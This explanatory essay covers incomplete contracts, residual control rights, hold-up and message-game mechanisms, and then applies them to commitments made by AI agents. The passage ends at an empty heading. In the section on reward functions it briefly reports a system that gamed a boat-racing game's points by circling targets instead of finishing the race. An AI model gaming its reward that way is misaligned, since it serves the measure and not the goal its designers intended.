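# Incomplete contracts and unforeseen contingencies as a precedent for AI commitments

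## What is an incomplete contract, and what counts as an AI commitment?

An incomplete contract is one that is silent, vague or unsuitable in some of the circumstances that may arise while it is in force. Economists and lawyers have studied such contracts for decades. The subject grew out of the question of why firms exist when people could in principle buy everything they need on a market, and it now includes corporate finance, patents and the organisation of government. Since the late 2010s, some people in artificial intelligence have also taken an interest, because someone instructing an AI system, like someone drafting a contract, cannot provide for every circumstance.

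### Complete and incomplete contracts

A contingency is an event or condition that could affect what the parties to a contract should do, such as a strike, a flood, a new law, or a fall in the price of coal. A complete contract specifies what each party must do in every contingency. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of Hart's Nobel lecture, describes it as covering everything that can ever happen. Such a contract always gives the parties a rule to follow, but the results need not be ideal. One party may still hide its effort or its information from the other, so the terms have to reward honesty and hard work, which costs something.

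Real contracts are not like this, and Hart says lawyers have long known it. Some leave out a contingency altogether. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) describes a publisher who orders a certain number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract has no provision for one. Other contracts address the contingency, but too vaguely to settle much. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* quotes the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry as saying that even billion-dollar commercial contracts are full of phrases like "best efforts" and "good faith".

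A contract can also look complete but not match what the parties intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a one-line agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Read literally, the agreement still applies if a hurricane has wiped out the crop or the peas arrive rotten, although neither party meant it to.

Economists do not agree on a sharper definition. In *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the field, Tirole (1999) complained that "incomplete" usually meant only that a modeller had ruled out some contracts by assumption. He also warned against treating every short contract as defective. If a simple contract already delivers the feasible outcome the parties want, it is only "apparently incomplete", and adding clauses would gain them nothing.

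### Why contracts have gaps

There are at least four reasons for a gap, and people often run them together.

A party may not have had an event in mind when it made the commitment. Such an event is an unforeseen contingency in the strict sense. Theorists call this state of mind unawareness, and it differs from thinking an event unlikely. A baker who takes a ten-year lease and puts the chance of a flood at one in a thousand has foreseen the flood and can insure against it. But if she never considered that the city might close the street to cars, she has not assigned that event any probability, even a low one.

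Or they may have imagined the event without being able to put it into words in advance. Such a contingency is indescribable, though the parties may still forecast its effect on their payoffs. Tirole's example is a research unit that agrees to produce an invention for a customer. They can't describe the invention in the contract, because the purpose of the research is to find out what it looks like. But they do know that if the research succeeds, one of several techniques, which they could label 1 to n, will have a known value to the customer and the others will have none.

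A contract can also be incomplete because drafting every clause would cost too much, even if the parties could draft any one of them. Grossman and Hart sketch this argument in a footnote. Suppose there are N possible states of the world, each of which requires choices about M activities, and the activities differ from state to state (different machines, say). A contract that settled everything would need N times M entries. With 1,000 states and 20 activities in each, that is 20,000 entries, nearly all of which will turn out to be irrelevant.

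Finally, the parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. Economists call such a fact unverifiable. The usual example is how hard a manager worked. Grossman and Hart assume that each manager can see what the other has put in, but that no judge can. The legal scholar Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, regards this problem as common in real litigation, where courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. A clause about an unverifiable fact may therefore be useless even if it is short, clear and easy to write.

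The four reasons call for different remedies. Better evidence helps when a court could not otherwise check the facts, and cheaper drafting helps when the contract would have to list many states. Neither helps when a party did not foresee the problem, as with the baker who never thought about the street.

Some gaps are deliberate, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several motives for them from the literature. The parties may prefer to settle a matter later, when they expect to know more, or they may trust a future judge to settle it with better information. A party may also keep quiet for its own advantage. For example, a supplier who privately expects a strike is unlikely to want to bring up strikes.

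### From Coase to Grossman and Hart

Coase described the idea of an incomplete contract before it had that name. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he asked why some production takes place under a manager's orders when prices could coordinate it. Part of his answer concerned long contracts. The further ahead a contract runs, the harder forecasting becomes, and the less sense it makes for the buyer to specify exactly what the supplier must do. The supplier may not mind which of several things it does, but the buyer does mind and doesn't yet know which one it will want. So the contract sets only the limits of what the buyer may ask for, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase said that when the buyer directs resources in this way, the result may be a firm.

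Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modelled the difference between a sales contract and an employment contract. He worked out when rational parties would prefer employment and how they would limit the employer's authority, which is the right to pick a decision from an agreed set. *Complexity and Contract* summarises his argument as saying that authority is attractive because the choice can wait until the uncertainty is resolved.

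Simon also described people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so", a condition he named bounded rationality. Oliver Williamson built on this idea, and in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he concluded from it that all complex contracts are incomplete. He also distinguished generic assets, which their owner can use to serve anyone, from assets specific to one trading partner. Once a firm has bought specific assets, the two sides depend on each other. If a large disturbance then occurs that their contract did not provide for, each side is tempted to abandon the spirit of cooperation, and the adjustment goes badly. But Williamson credited people with "feasible foresight", meaning that they cannot list every contingency but can look ahead and see that a certain kind of trouble is likely.

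This tradition lacked a formal model of the gap itself. Hart recalls that in the summer of 1983 he and Sanford Grossman spent ten days on the question of why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it. They got nowhere until they noticed that they had been assuming complete contracts. Once they dropped that assumption, they had to ask who has the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. They called this the residual control right, and in their 1986 paper they identified it with ownership. In the publisher's case, the owner of the printing press decides whether the extra print run happens.

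### The hold-up problem

Grossman and Hart asked why the answer should matter, given that parties who find a gap can usually renegotiate, meaning they all agree to replace the terms. In their model, renegotiation costs nothing and always ends in an efficient deal, so the damage happens before the parties renegotiate.

Hart gives the example of a power plant that might locate beside a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can be impure in many ways, and the contract does not list them all. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. The contract allows high-ash coal, which is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. The mine can now demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up, where one party uses later bargaining to capture part of the return on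 the other's investment. The prospect of hold-up discourages the investment.

A simpler case with invented numbers shows the size of the loss. A seller and a buyer will trade next year and produce a surplus of 40, which is the value of the goods to the buyer minus the seller's cost of making them. If the seller first spends 30 on tools that fit only this buyer's product, the surplus rises to 80. After subtracting the cost of the tools, the two would have 50 between them, 10 more than without the tools.

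But they cannot yet describe the product, so they put off setting the price until next year. By then the seller has spent its 30. Neither side can get any of the surplus without the other, and they split it equally, the same rule Grossman and Hart use for the gains from renegotiation.

| | Seller invests | Seller does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus from trade | 80 | 40 |
| Buyer's half | 40 | 20 |
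| Seller's half | 40 | 20 |
| Seller's earlier spending | 30 | 0 |
| Seller's net gain | 10 | 20 |
| Net gain of both together | 50 | 40 |

The seller's share rises by only 20, which does not cover the 30. It keeps its money, and 10 of net value is lost.

The buyer could fix this by paying towards the tools in advance. With an upfront payment of 15, the buyer and a seller who invests each end up with 25 instead of 20. This works if a court can check that the seller bought the tools. If it can't, the seller can keep the 15, skip the tools and end up with 35. Hart makes the same point about the power plant. A contract can require the plant to locate next to the mine, but perhaps not to install a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently.

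Another option is to give the seller a bigger share. The seller needs at least three quarters of the surplus, because three quarters of the extra 40 covers the 30 the investment costs. But if the buyer can also make a private investment that costs 30 and adds 40, the buyer needs three quarters too, and the two can't both get that much. Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership as a partial remedy for hold-up starts from conflicts of this kind.

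Both parties in this example foresee the bargaining, and the seller declines to invest because of it. A naive seller who expected to keep the whole gain would buy the tools and end up with 10 instead of 20, but the pair would be better off by 10. So the standard model of incomplete contracts assumes parties who cannot describe future events in a contract but can calculate what those events will pay them. Tirole thought that combination suspicious, and much of the later theoretical dispute is about whether it is consistent.

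### Three kinds of AI commitment

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this theory to AI reward functions. A reward function is the rule that sets how much each action is worth to a learning system in each situation. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race. Its reward function was the equivalent of the contract for peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that reward functions have gaps for most of the same reasons that contracts do. Designers fail to think of a situation, decide that coding for it is not worth the effort, or want something that no known technique can teach.

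Their comparison concerns what a designer asks of a machine. AI systems that act on someone's behalf (AI agents) can also bind themselves to other people and other agents. Here, an AI commitment is a promise, program or fixed policy that limits what an AI agent will do later. Extending the theory of incomplete contracts to such commitments is an inference from the work on reward functions, and the three cases below are invented.

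The most familiar kind of AI commitment is a promise in natural language. Suppose an AI agent that manages appointments for a dental practice writes to a patient, "Your dentist will see you at three on the first Thursday of every month." The practice then merges with another, and the dentist starts spending Thursdays in a town forty kilometres away. Nobody had asked whether the appointment was tied to the dentist or to the original location. The ordinary remedies for an incomplete contract are available in this case. The patient and the practice can renegotiate. If they disagree and the promise is legally binding, a court may apply a default rule, which is a term the law supplies when a contract doesn't cover an issue and which the parties were free to replace with their own.

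A self-executing program is a commitment that carries itself out. Suppose an AI travel agent sets up a program that pays a traveller 200 euros whenever the airline's data feed shows a landing more than three hours late. Fog diverts the plane to another airport, where it lands on time, and the traveller gets home by bus five hours late. The feed shows an on-time landing, so the program pays nothing. Code of this sort always produces some result, even if the result is that no money moves, so a gap in its terms leads to the wrong outcome rather than to silence. The same happened with the peas, but here no judge reads the terms before they take effect. An event is also verifiable only if the data feed records it, so the program would pay nothing even if everyone on the bus could confirm the delay.

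The remaining kind is a policy fixed inside the agent, by training or by its settings. For example, a household's shopping agent might have a policy of never again buying from a shop that raises a price after quoting it. Shops that know about the policy stick to their quotes. Then a new law puts a ten-cent deposit on bottles, and every shop in town adds ten cents between quote and delivery. The agent stops buying from all of them, and the household has nowhere to buy milk.

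Because no shop ever agreed to that policy, any change to it would be a unilateral revision rather than a renegotiation. A unilateral revision changes a commitment without the consent of those who rely on it or are its target. In this case revision looks like common sense. But if the agent can also drop the policy whenever a shop offers it a good enough excuse, the policy no longer deters anyone. Some decision theorists have described an updateless agent, which keeps to the policy it would have chosen at the outset even when what it learns later makes another act look better. Such an agent might go on boycotting the shops.

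Which results about incomplete contracts also apply to the binding commitments of AI agents? These results concern who decides in situations the terms don't cover, when the terms may change, and what fills the gaps. Which of them fail because an AI agent's commitment can be one-sided, executed by code, and beyond the reach of any court?

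## Who decides what the contract leaves open?

Grossman and Hart answered that the owner of the asset decides, as the owner of the printing press does in the publisher's case. Hart then extended the theory with John Moore, and economists call the result the property-rights theory of the firm. Schmitz describes it as modern economics' leading explanation of why some transactions take place inside firms and others on the market.

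Residual control affects what each party could do if talks over a gap in the contract broke down, which economists call its outside option. A party with a better outside option gets more out of the talks, so it has more reason to invest beforehand. In Grossman and Hart's model the talks never break down, but what each party would get if they did still distorts how much it invests.

### Who should own the workshop?

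The seller in the earlier hold-up example could spend 30 on tools and raise the surplus from 40 to 80, but it would get only half of the extra 40. That example assumed that neither side could earn anything without the other. Now suppose the seller makes the goods in a workshop, and whoever owns the workshop could continue without the other side, though less profitably. A seller with both the workshop and the tools could make 30 by selling the goods to another customer. Without the workshop, the tools are useless to it.

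The buyer can also invest by spending 15 on training its sales staff, which adds 20 to the surplus. If the buyer owned the workshop, it could hire someone else to run it, and the training would be worth 15 to the buyer even without this seller. A party that doesn't invest, or doesn't own the workshop, has an outside option of zero.

As before, the two split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. Call the surplus S, the seller's outside option s and the buyer's outside option b. The seller receives

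s + ½(S − s − b) = ½(S + s − b)

Because the seller's tools have no effect on b, the seller's return on them is half the rise in the surplus plus half the rise in its own outside option. If the seller owns the workshop, that is half of 40 plus half of 30, or 35, so it spends the 30 on the tools. If the buyer owns the workshop, the seller's return is 20, so it doesn't buy them. The same calculation for the buyer gives 17.5 if it owns the workshop (half of 20 plus half of 15) and 10 if it doesn't.

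| | Seller owns the workshop | Buyer owns the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's return on spending 30 | 35 | 20 |
| Buyer's return on spending 15 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Who invests | Seller only | Buyer only |
| Surplus from trade | 80 | 60 |
| Spending | 30 | 15 |
| Net gain of both together | 50 | 45 |

The two parties together end up with 5 more if the seller owns the workshop than if the buyer does, but either way one worthwhile investment isn't made. If both parties invested, they would have 55 between them. With these numbers, a buyer who started out owning the workshop would be better off giving it to the seller, because each party ends up with 25 if the seller owns it and 22.5 if the buyer does.

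Sharing the workshop would be worse still. If each party could veto its use, neither would have an outside option worth anything, so neither would invest, and the net gain would fall to 40. This matches a general result in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990), as summarised in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize.

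Ownership encourages investment only if investing improves the owner's outside option. Suppose the seller could rent out the empty workshop for 30 whether or not it bought the tools. Owning the workshop would then get the seller a better price from the buyer but give it no extra reason to buy the tools.

Ownership can also lead to too much investment. Say the tools add only 20 to the surplus but 45 to the seller's outside option. The seller's return is 32.5 and the tools cost 30, so it buys them, and the pair is worse off by 10. Grossman and Hart expected that when one manager controls both firms, that manager invests too much to strengthen its position and the other invests too little. If each manager keeps its own firm, both usually invest a moderate amount, which is better when both investments matter.

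### Why firms don't buy everything

The owner of the power plant in Hart's coal example could avoid hold-up by buying the mine. They could then order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal, and replace her if she refused. The owner would therefore be willing to build the plant next to the mine.

But Hart concludes that the mine manager would lose some of her incentive to come up with ideas. When she owned the mine, she could try out an idea for running it more cheaply and keep the savings. As an employee she would need permission, and her new boss could demand part of the gain in return. Whether the plant should buy the mine depends on which loss is bigger.

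Grossman and Hart rule out an enforceable promise by the plant's owner to leave the manager alone except when ash content is at stake. Residual rights are powers over matters that the parties could not specify in advance, so the parties can't write an enforceable list of the occasions when the owner won't use them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1986 found it much harder to explain why firms stay separate than why they merge.

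Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to private prisons in 1997. Governments write detailed contracts with prison companies, covering food, hygiene and health care. But they argued that the contracts leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards, so a company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified staff. A government that runs its own prison can forbid this, but a company has more incentive to look for better methods, including for rehabilitation. They concluded that the case for private management is weak in maximum-security prisons and stronger in halfway houses.

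Buying an asset doesn't achieve much if the other person is indispensable. Grossman and Hart's example is a law firm with one lawyer and one client. If the client buys the firm, it may be no better able to make the lawyer do extra work than before. The theory is about control over things, which gives control over people only indirectly. An AI agent's promise may not involve any asset that someone could own, so the right to settle open questions would have to come from something else, such as a clause. This is an inference from the theory, which was not written with AI agents in mind.

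### A chef, a skipper and a tycoon

Hart and Moore defined ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from an asset. They used this definition to explain how an employer differs from a customer. A dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, while an employer who owns the assets can dismiss one worker and keep the other workers and the machines.

Their example is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one passenger, a tycoon, wants and can afford. The meals will be worth 240 to him. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to reach a deal with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper, and the chef gets half of 240, which is 120 and more than covers the cost of his training.

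The chef would also train if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 to learn the history of the local islands, which adds another 240 to the value of the trip. Only the tycoon's ownership gives both of them a reason to invest. So it can make sense for the owner to be somebody who invests nothing, as long as he is indispensable.

The yacht example also shows why things that work only together should have one owner. In another version, other customers can use the yacht too, and the tycoon also has an investment to make. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, each would need the other's consent to sail, and the tycoon would need the consent of both. If the chef owned the hull as well, the return on his investment would rise from 120 to the full 240. The tycoon would have one fewer person to bargain with, so his return would rise from 80 to 120. The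 skipper's would stay at 120, because he would need the chef's consent either way.

### Control that shifts with events

A contract can also let circumstances determine which party has control. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled this in 1992 with an investor and a manager who has no money of her own. The manager gets private benefits from running the company, such as pursuing a vision or being the boss, which she can't transfer to anyone else.

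In an invented example, an investor puts 60 into a company and is due all its profit. Good and bad times are equally likely.

| | Profit | Manager's private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times, carry on | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Good times, sell up | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Bad times, carry on | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Bad times, sell up | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An investor with full control would sell the business even in good times, to make 70 instead of 60, and 20 of total value would be lost. The manager would pay 10 to stop the sale, but she has no money. If the manager has full control, she can insist on continuing in bad times. The investor would have to pay her to agree to sell, and after an equal split of the gain it would keep only 20 of the 60 in proceeds. It would then expect an average of 40 back on an investment of 60, so it wouldn't invest.

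If the manager has control in good times and the investor has it in bad times, the company makes the better choice in both cases. The investor gets 60 either way and recovers its money. Hart describes this as the typical result when profits, but not private benefits, vary a lot between good and bad times.

Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found something similar in venture capital contracts for technology start-ups. Hart reports that these contracts often tie voting rights to measures a court can verify. For example, an investor might get control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. If the company does very well, the investor might give up most of its control rights. The contracts fit Aghion and Bolton's model quite closely, because control moves when an event occurs, even if the manager has not broken a promise.

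With ordinary debt, control shifts to the lender when the borrower fails to pay. This can destroy value even if everyone behaves sensibly. In one of Hart's examples, a manager owes 80 now but has only 40. Her assets would produce 100 next year, or the lender can sell them today for 60. The lender would wait if she could credibly promise it more than 60 of next year's 100. But in this model she can pocket next year's money, and the lender will have nothing left to threaten her with. So the lender sells for 60, and the other 40 is lost.

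### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 paper, Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A hospital director, for example, may have the final say over which scanner to buy but know little about scanners. If she generally trusts the radiologist's judgement, she will approve whatever he recommends. She then has formal authority and he has real authority, even though no contract gives it to him.

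She could study the scanners herself and overrule him when they disagree. But if he expects to be overruled, he has less reason to spend his evenings comparing scanners. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation increases the agent's initiative but reduces the principal's control. Delegation should also lead people to gather "soft" information, the kind they can't credibly pass up a hierarchy. Several studies of bank lending support this.

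If an AI agent knows much more about the options than the person who has to approve its decisions, that person could end up in the director's position. This too is an inference, because Aghion and Tirole were writing about human organisations. But it suggests that the person named to decide open questions may not be the one who decides them in practice.

### Do owners match the theory?

Grossman and Hart tested their theory on American insurance. Some agents own their client list and can take the clients to another insurer. Others sell for a company that owns the list and keeps the clients when the agent leaves.

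Good service from an insurance agent makes a client more likely to renew. Since the company can't easily verify an agent's effort, it pays for that effort through commissions on renewals. But the company might then raise its prices or cut its service in the agent's region, and clients would leave. An agent who owns the client list can place them with another insurer and still earn a commission. If agents own the lists, though, the company has less reason to spend money on finding clients. So agents should own the list where renewals depend heavily on their work, and companies should own it where clients tend to stay anyway.

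Consistent with this, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where most policies are short, and about 12 percent in life insurance. There was a similar difference within life insurance. Of the agents selling term policies, which need renewing every few years, 46.2 percent said they often placed clients with companies that leave the list to the agent, compared with 19.4 percent for whole-life policies.

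These are correlations from one industry, collected by the people who proposed the theory, and policy length is unlikely to explain everything. Independent agents had 47 percent of the market for private car liability insurance and 96 percent of the market for surety bonds, which guarantee that someone will meet an obligation. In 1982 Howard Marvel had argued instead that insurers who advertise heavily need captive agents, because independent ones could take the customers that the advertising attracted and send them to a cheaper company. Grossman and Hart replied that this does not explain why captive agents are so much more common in life insurance.

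Later researchers looked at other industries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who used spending on technology as a stand-in for investments that a contract can't cover. Manufacturers were more likely to own their suppliers if the manufacturer spent heavily on technology, and less likely if the supplier did. In Mexico, Christopher Woodruff found that shoe retailers more often owned their shops in the parts of the market where fashion changed quickly and choosing the right stock mattered most.

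The Academy is careful about how much such patterns prove. For example, petrol station managers are more likely to own the station if it also does car repairs. This could be because the quality of a repair is hard to check, as the property-rights theory would suggest. Or it could be because repairs distract managers from serving customers at the pump, and owning the station gives them a reason to do both.

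### Objections

The results depend on how people bargain. *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, by Hart's co-author Moore, lists this among the theory's weaknesses and credits the point to David de Meza and Ben Lockwood. Suppose the parties split the whole surplus equally unless one of them could do better by walking away. In the workshop example, a seller who owns the workshop and buys the tools could make 30 alone. An equal split of 80 gives the seller 40, so a threat to leave would not be believable. The seller would get the same 40 without the workshop, so owning it doesn't lead the seller to buy the tools. The buyer wouldn't invest as owner either, so ownership makes no difference in this case, although the costs and benefits are the same as before.

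Moore also thinks the theory puts too much weight on investments and too little on bad decisions afterwards. It assumes the parties always reach an efficient deal once they find the gap. He prefers an earlier model by Grossman and Hart, in which the contract sets a price and the parties can't renegotiate it. Suppose the price is 50, payable only if the goods change hands. A buyer with the right to insist on delivery will do so whenever the goods are worth more than 50 to it, even if they are worth 60 and cost the seller 80 to make. If the goods are worth 45 and cost 20, the buyer will refuse them, though trading would have created a gain of 25. Giving the seller control, or requiring both to agree, leads to different mistakes. So in this model, who has control matters even if nobody has invested anything.

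In *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, Holmstrom (1999) objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Most large assets belong to firms.

The most damaging objection is that a better contract might make ownership unnecessary. The parties in the workshop example could agree at the start that the seller will make one offer next year, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. The seller can then ask for nearly the whole surplus, so the seller buys the tools whoever owns the workshop. If the buyer owns the workshop, the seller's offer also has to match what the buyer could earn alone. Training the sales staff raises those earnings by 15, which is what the training costs. The buyer breaks even and might as well invest, in which case the pair gets the full 55, which ownership alone could not achieve.

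Hart describes a similar arrangement for the power plant and the mine, in which one has the bargaining power and the other has ownership. He then explains that Eric Maskin and Tirole showed in 1999 that a cleverly designed procedure in the contract could make ownership unnecessary too. He accepts that his theory can be rescued from this argument, but says he isn't comfortable with the assumptions this requires.

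He finds it more telling that he knows of no real contract with such a procedure, and of few that assign bargaining power directly. Judges might refuse to enforce such terms, but he doubts this is the whole explanation, since there are plenty of smart judges and they had had eighteen years to get used to the idea. He concludes that people are not fully rational when they write contracts. He calls this conclusion unfortunate in many ways, because there is one way to model rational people and perhaps infinitely many ways to model irrational ones.

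## Do unforeseen contingencies matter if the parties can forecast payoffs?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, started with parties who can't describe future events but can calculate their payoffs from them, a combination Tirole found suspicious. The seller in the hold-up example calculates payoffs by dynamic programming, which means working out what will happen at the last stage, then what to do at the stage before it, and so on back to the present.

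Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can forecast their payoffs know enough to write a better contract than the models allow. People care about a contingency because of its effect on their payoffs, so the parties can agree on payoffs now and fill in the physical details once they know them. Under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events do as well as if they could. Economists call this result the irrelevance theorem.

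### Paying for a toy nobody has invented

Suppose a toy company hires a design studio in January to come up with a toy for next Christmas. Neither knows what the toy will be, but both expect that one of the toys the studio could offer will be worth 100 to the company and the others nothing.

Maskin and Tirole mention a simple contract for a case like this. Once the studio knows what it can make, it names a toy. The company either accepts and pays 100, or rejects the toy and pays nothing. The studio earns nothing by naming a useless toy, because the company would reject it. At 100 the company only breaks even on the right toy, but a price of 99 would give it a reason to accept. The studio therefore keeps nearly all the value of its idea and has a strong reason to look for a good one. The studio can give the company a share by paying it a sum when they sign.

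A studio with no money couldn't make that payment. Tirole analyses this case using a research unit and its customer, and finds that any price between zero and the full value of the invention will work. A higher price makes the unit try harder but leaves less for the customer, so she picks the price that best balances the two. She would face the same trade-off if she could describe the invention in advance, so being unable to describe it makes her no worse off.

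All this assumes that the two can't make a new deal after a rejection. If they could, the company might turn down the right toy and then offer 50 for it.

The fixed price also causes trouble if the toy's value is uncertain. If the right toy turns out to be worth 70 and costs 40 to make, the company won't pay 100 for it, and the parties miss out on a gain of 30. In an imaginary dialogue written by Tirole, a defender of incomplete-contract models raises this objection, and a critic replies that the model should then include the uncertainty about payoffs.

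### Contracts written in numbers

Suppose the company and the studio think next year could go one of two ways, and that either way there will be two toys to choose from. They can't picture the toys, so they number them.

| | Worth to the company | Cost to the studio | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong year, toy 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Strong year, toy 2 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Weak year, toy 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
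| Weak year, toy 2 | 45 | 15 | 30 |

"Toy 1" means whichever toy turns out to have those payoffs. The two can still sign a contract under which the studio makes toy 1 for 85 in a strong year and toy 2 for 30 in a weak year. The company then gains 15 either way, while the studio gains 45 in a strong year and 15 in a weak one. The studio therefore keeps the full extra 30 from a strong year, and the company can't take a share of it if the studio's work makes a strong year more likely.

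Maskin and Tirole call this a number-based contract. A table v lists the payoffs for numbered actions, and the contract f assigns each possible table an action number k and a division of money y. A state of the world consists of the set X of physical actions the parties can take, the table v that applies, and a "deciphering key" σ that matches each number to a physical action. When the parties sign, they know which tables are possible and how likely each one is. They learn X and σ later.

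Maskin and Tirole draw a rough analogy with a 1953 result by Kenneth Arrow. He showed that instead of buying every good in advance for every possible state of the world, people can buy securities that pay out money in particular states, then buy the goods once they know which state has occurred. The number-based contract is like the securities, and choosing the actual toy is like buying the goods later.

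Suppose it is a strong year, and the toys turn out to be a plush octopus (toy 1) and a wooden crane (toy 2). Both parties know this. A court can check whether the studio is able to make a given toy, but it doesn't know the payoffs or the key. The studio would like to claim that the crane is toy 1, because it would then collect 85 for a toy that costs 15 to make.

### The message game

To deal with such lies, the contract includes a message game, in which the parties' later statements and challenges determine the outcome. The easiest version assumes that both parties value money the same way in every state, that fines can be as large as necessary, and that not trading is always possible and worth zero to both. The contract must also be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

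The studio moves first by announcing the list of toys it can make, the table of payoffs for both sides, and the key. If the company accepts, the contract applies to whatever the studio announced. If the company challenges the announcement, the studio immediately pays the company a large fine P, say 1,000. The next step depends on what the company disputes.

The company might dispute the list by showing that the studio left out a toy it could make or included one it couldn't, which the court can check. No toy is then made, and the studio loses 1,000.

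The company might instead dispute the studio's costs. Suppose the studio has called the crane toy 1, which implies that the crane costs 40 to make. The company lets it choose between making the crane without payment and paying 30 to make nothing. This studio's cost is only 15, so it makes the crane, which shows that its claim was false. A studio with a cost of 40 would pay the 30. The challenge would then fail, and the company would owe a fine of 2P, or 2,000, to a third party. Since it had already received 1,000, it would be 1,000 worse off overall.

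The same test works for any claim about what something is worth to someone. The challenger names a sum slightly above or below the claimed value, and the person who made the claim has to choose between the thing and the money. Someone who told the truth will take the money if the sum is above the claimed value and keep the thing if it is below.

Finally, the company might dispute what the studio said about the company's own values. Suppose it is a weak year but the studio announces a strong one. The studio's costs are the same in both, so it has reported them correctly, but it has said toy 1 is worth 100 to the company when it is worth 50. Unless the company objects, it will have to pay 85 for the toy. The company challenges by announcing its true values, and it passes the 1,000 on to a third party. If the studio accepts the correction, the contract applies to the corrected table, and the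 company gets toy 2 for 30.

The studio can also counter-challenge. The company then pays the studio another 1,000 and takes the test itself, say by choosing between toy 1 for free and 60 in cash. A company that values the toy at 50 takes the cash, as it would if its claim were true, so the counter-challenge fails and the studio owes 2,000 to a third party. The studio therefore won't counter-challenge a true correction.

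The counter-challenge is needed because the company can lie too. In a strong year it might pretend the year is weak to buy the crane, worth 60 to it, for 30, which would double its gain from 15 to 30. But the studio can offer it a choice between the octopus for free and 75 in cash. The company has claimed that the octopus is worth 50 to it, but it is really worth 100, so it takes the octopus and loses 1,000 in fines.

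With P set at 1,000, the net fines are as follows.

| | Studio | Company |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Company shows that the studio lied about its list or costs | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Company challenges the studio's costs and fails | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Company corrects its own values, studio accepts | −1,000 | 0 |
| Company corrects its own values, studio shows that it lied | 0 | −1,000 |
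| Company corrects its own values, studio counter-challenges and fails | −2,000 | −1,000 |

Working backwards from the final test shows why both sides tell the truth. In that test, people choose what they prefer, so a valid challenge succeeds and a false one fails. The company therefore never gains from a false challenge, and it will challenge any lie that harms it. Because the contract is Pareto-optimal, the studio can't gain from a lie that doesn't harm the company. So the studio tells the truth, the company accepts, and nobody pays a fine. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each side's plan is the best available from every point in the game onwards, so neither relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

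The fine of 2,000 has to go to an outsider. If the studio received it when the company's challenge failed, the studio would choose the answer that made the challenge fail, even when the company was right. But if the fine goes to an outsider, the company and the studio have a reason to split the money between themselves instead, which is one way renegotiation can undermine the game.

### When both sides have to invest

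In the workshop example, ownership could get one side to invest but not both. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) used a simpler message game to show how a contract could do better when each side's investment benefits the other.

In this example with invented numbers, the studio can spend 30 on research that raises the toy's value to the company from 60 to 100. The company can spend 15 to develop a component that cuts the studio's production cost from 40 to 20. If they waited and split the gain from trade equally, the studio would get back 20 of its 30 and the company 10 of its 15, so neither would invest.

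Maskin sets the price at v + c + k, where v is what the good is worth to the buyer, c is what it costs the seller, and k is a constant. Let k be −50.

| | Both invest | Only the studio | Only the company | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the company | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Production cost | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Price | 70 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Studio's net gain | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Company's net gain | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
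| Net gain of both together | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The price rises by one for every extra unit the toy is worth, so the studio keeps the full benefit of its research. It falls by one for every unit of cost saved, so the company gets the full saving from its component. Each side does better by investing, whatever the other side does. The constant in the price only affects how they split the total.

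For this to work, the company and the studio have to report v and c truthfully. If the toy is worth 100 to the company, it would like to report 60, which would cut the price from 70 to 30. In Maskin's game the studio can challenge that report. The company then pays a fine f and chooses between buying the toy for 80 and walking away. It would walk away if the toy were worth only 60 to it, so buying proves that it lied. A truthful company would make the choice that fits its report, and the studio would then owe a fine of 2f. The company can challenge the studio's reported cost in the same way.

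### The theorem and its conditions

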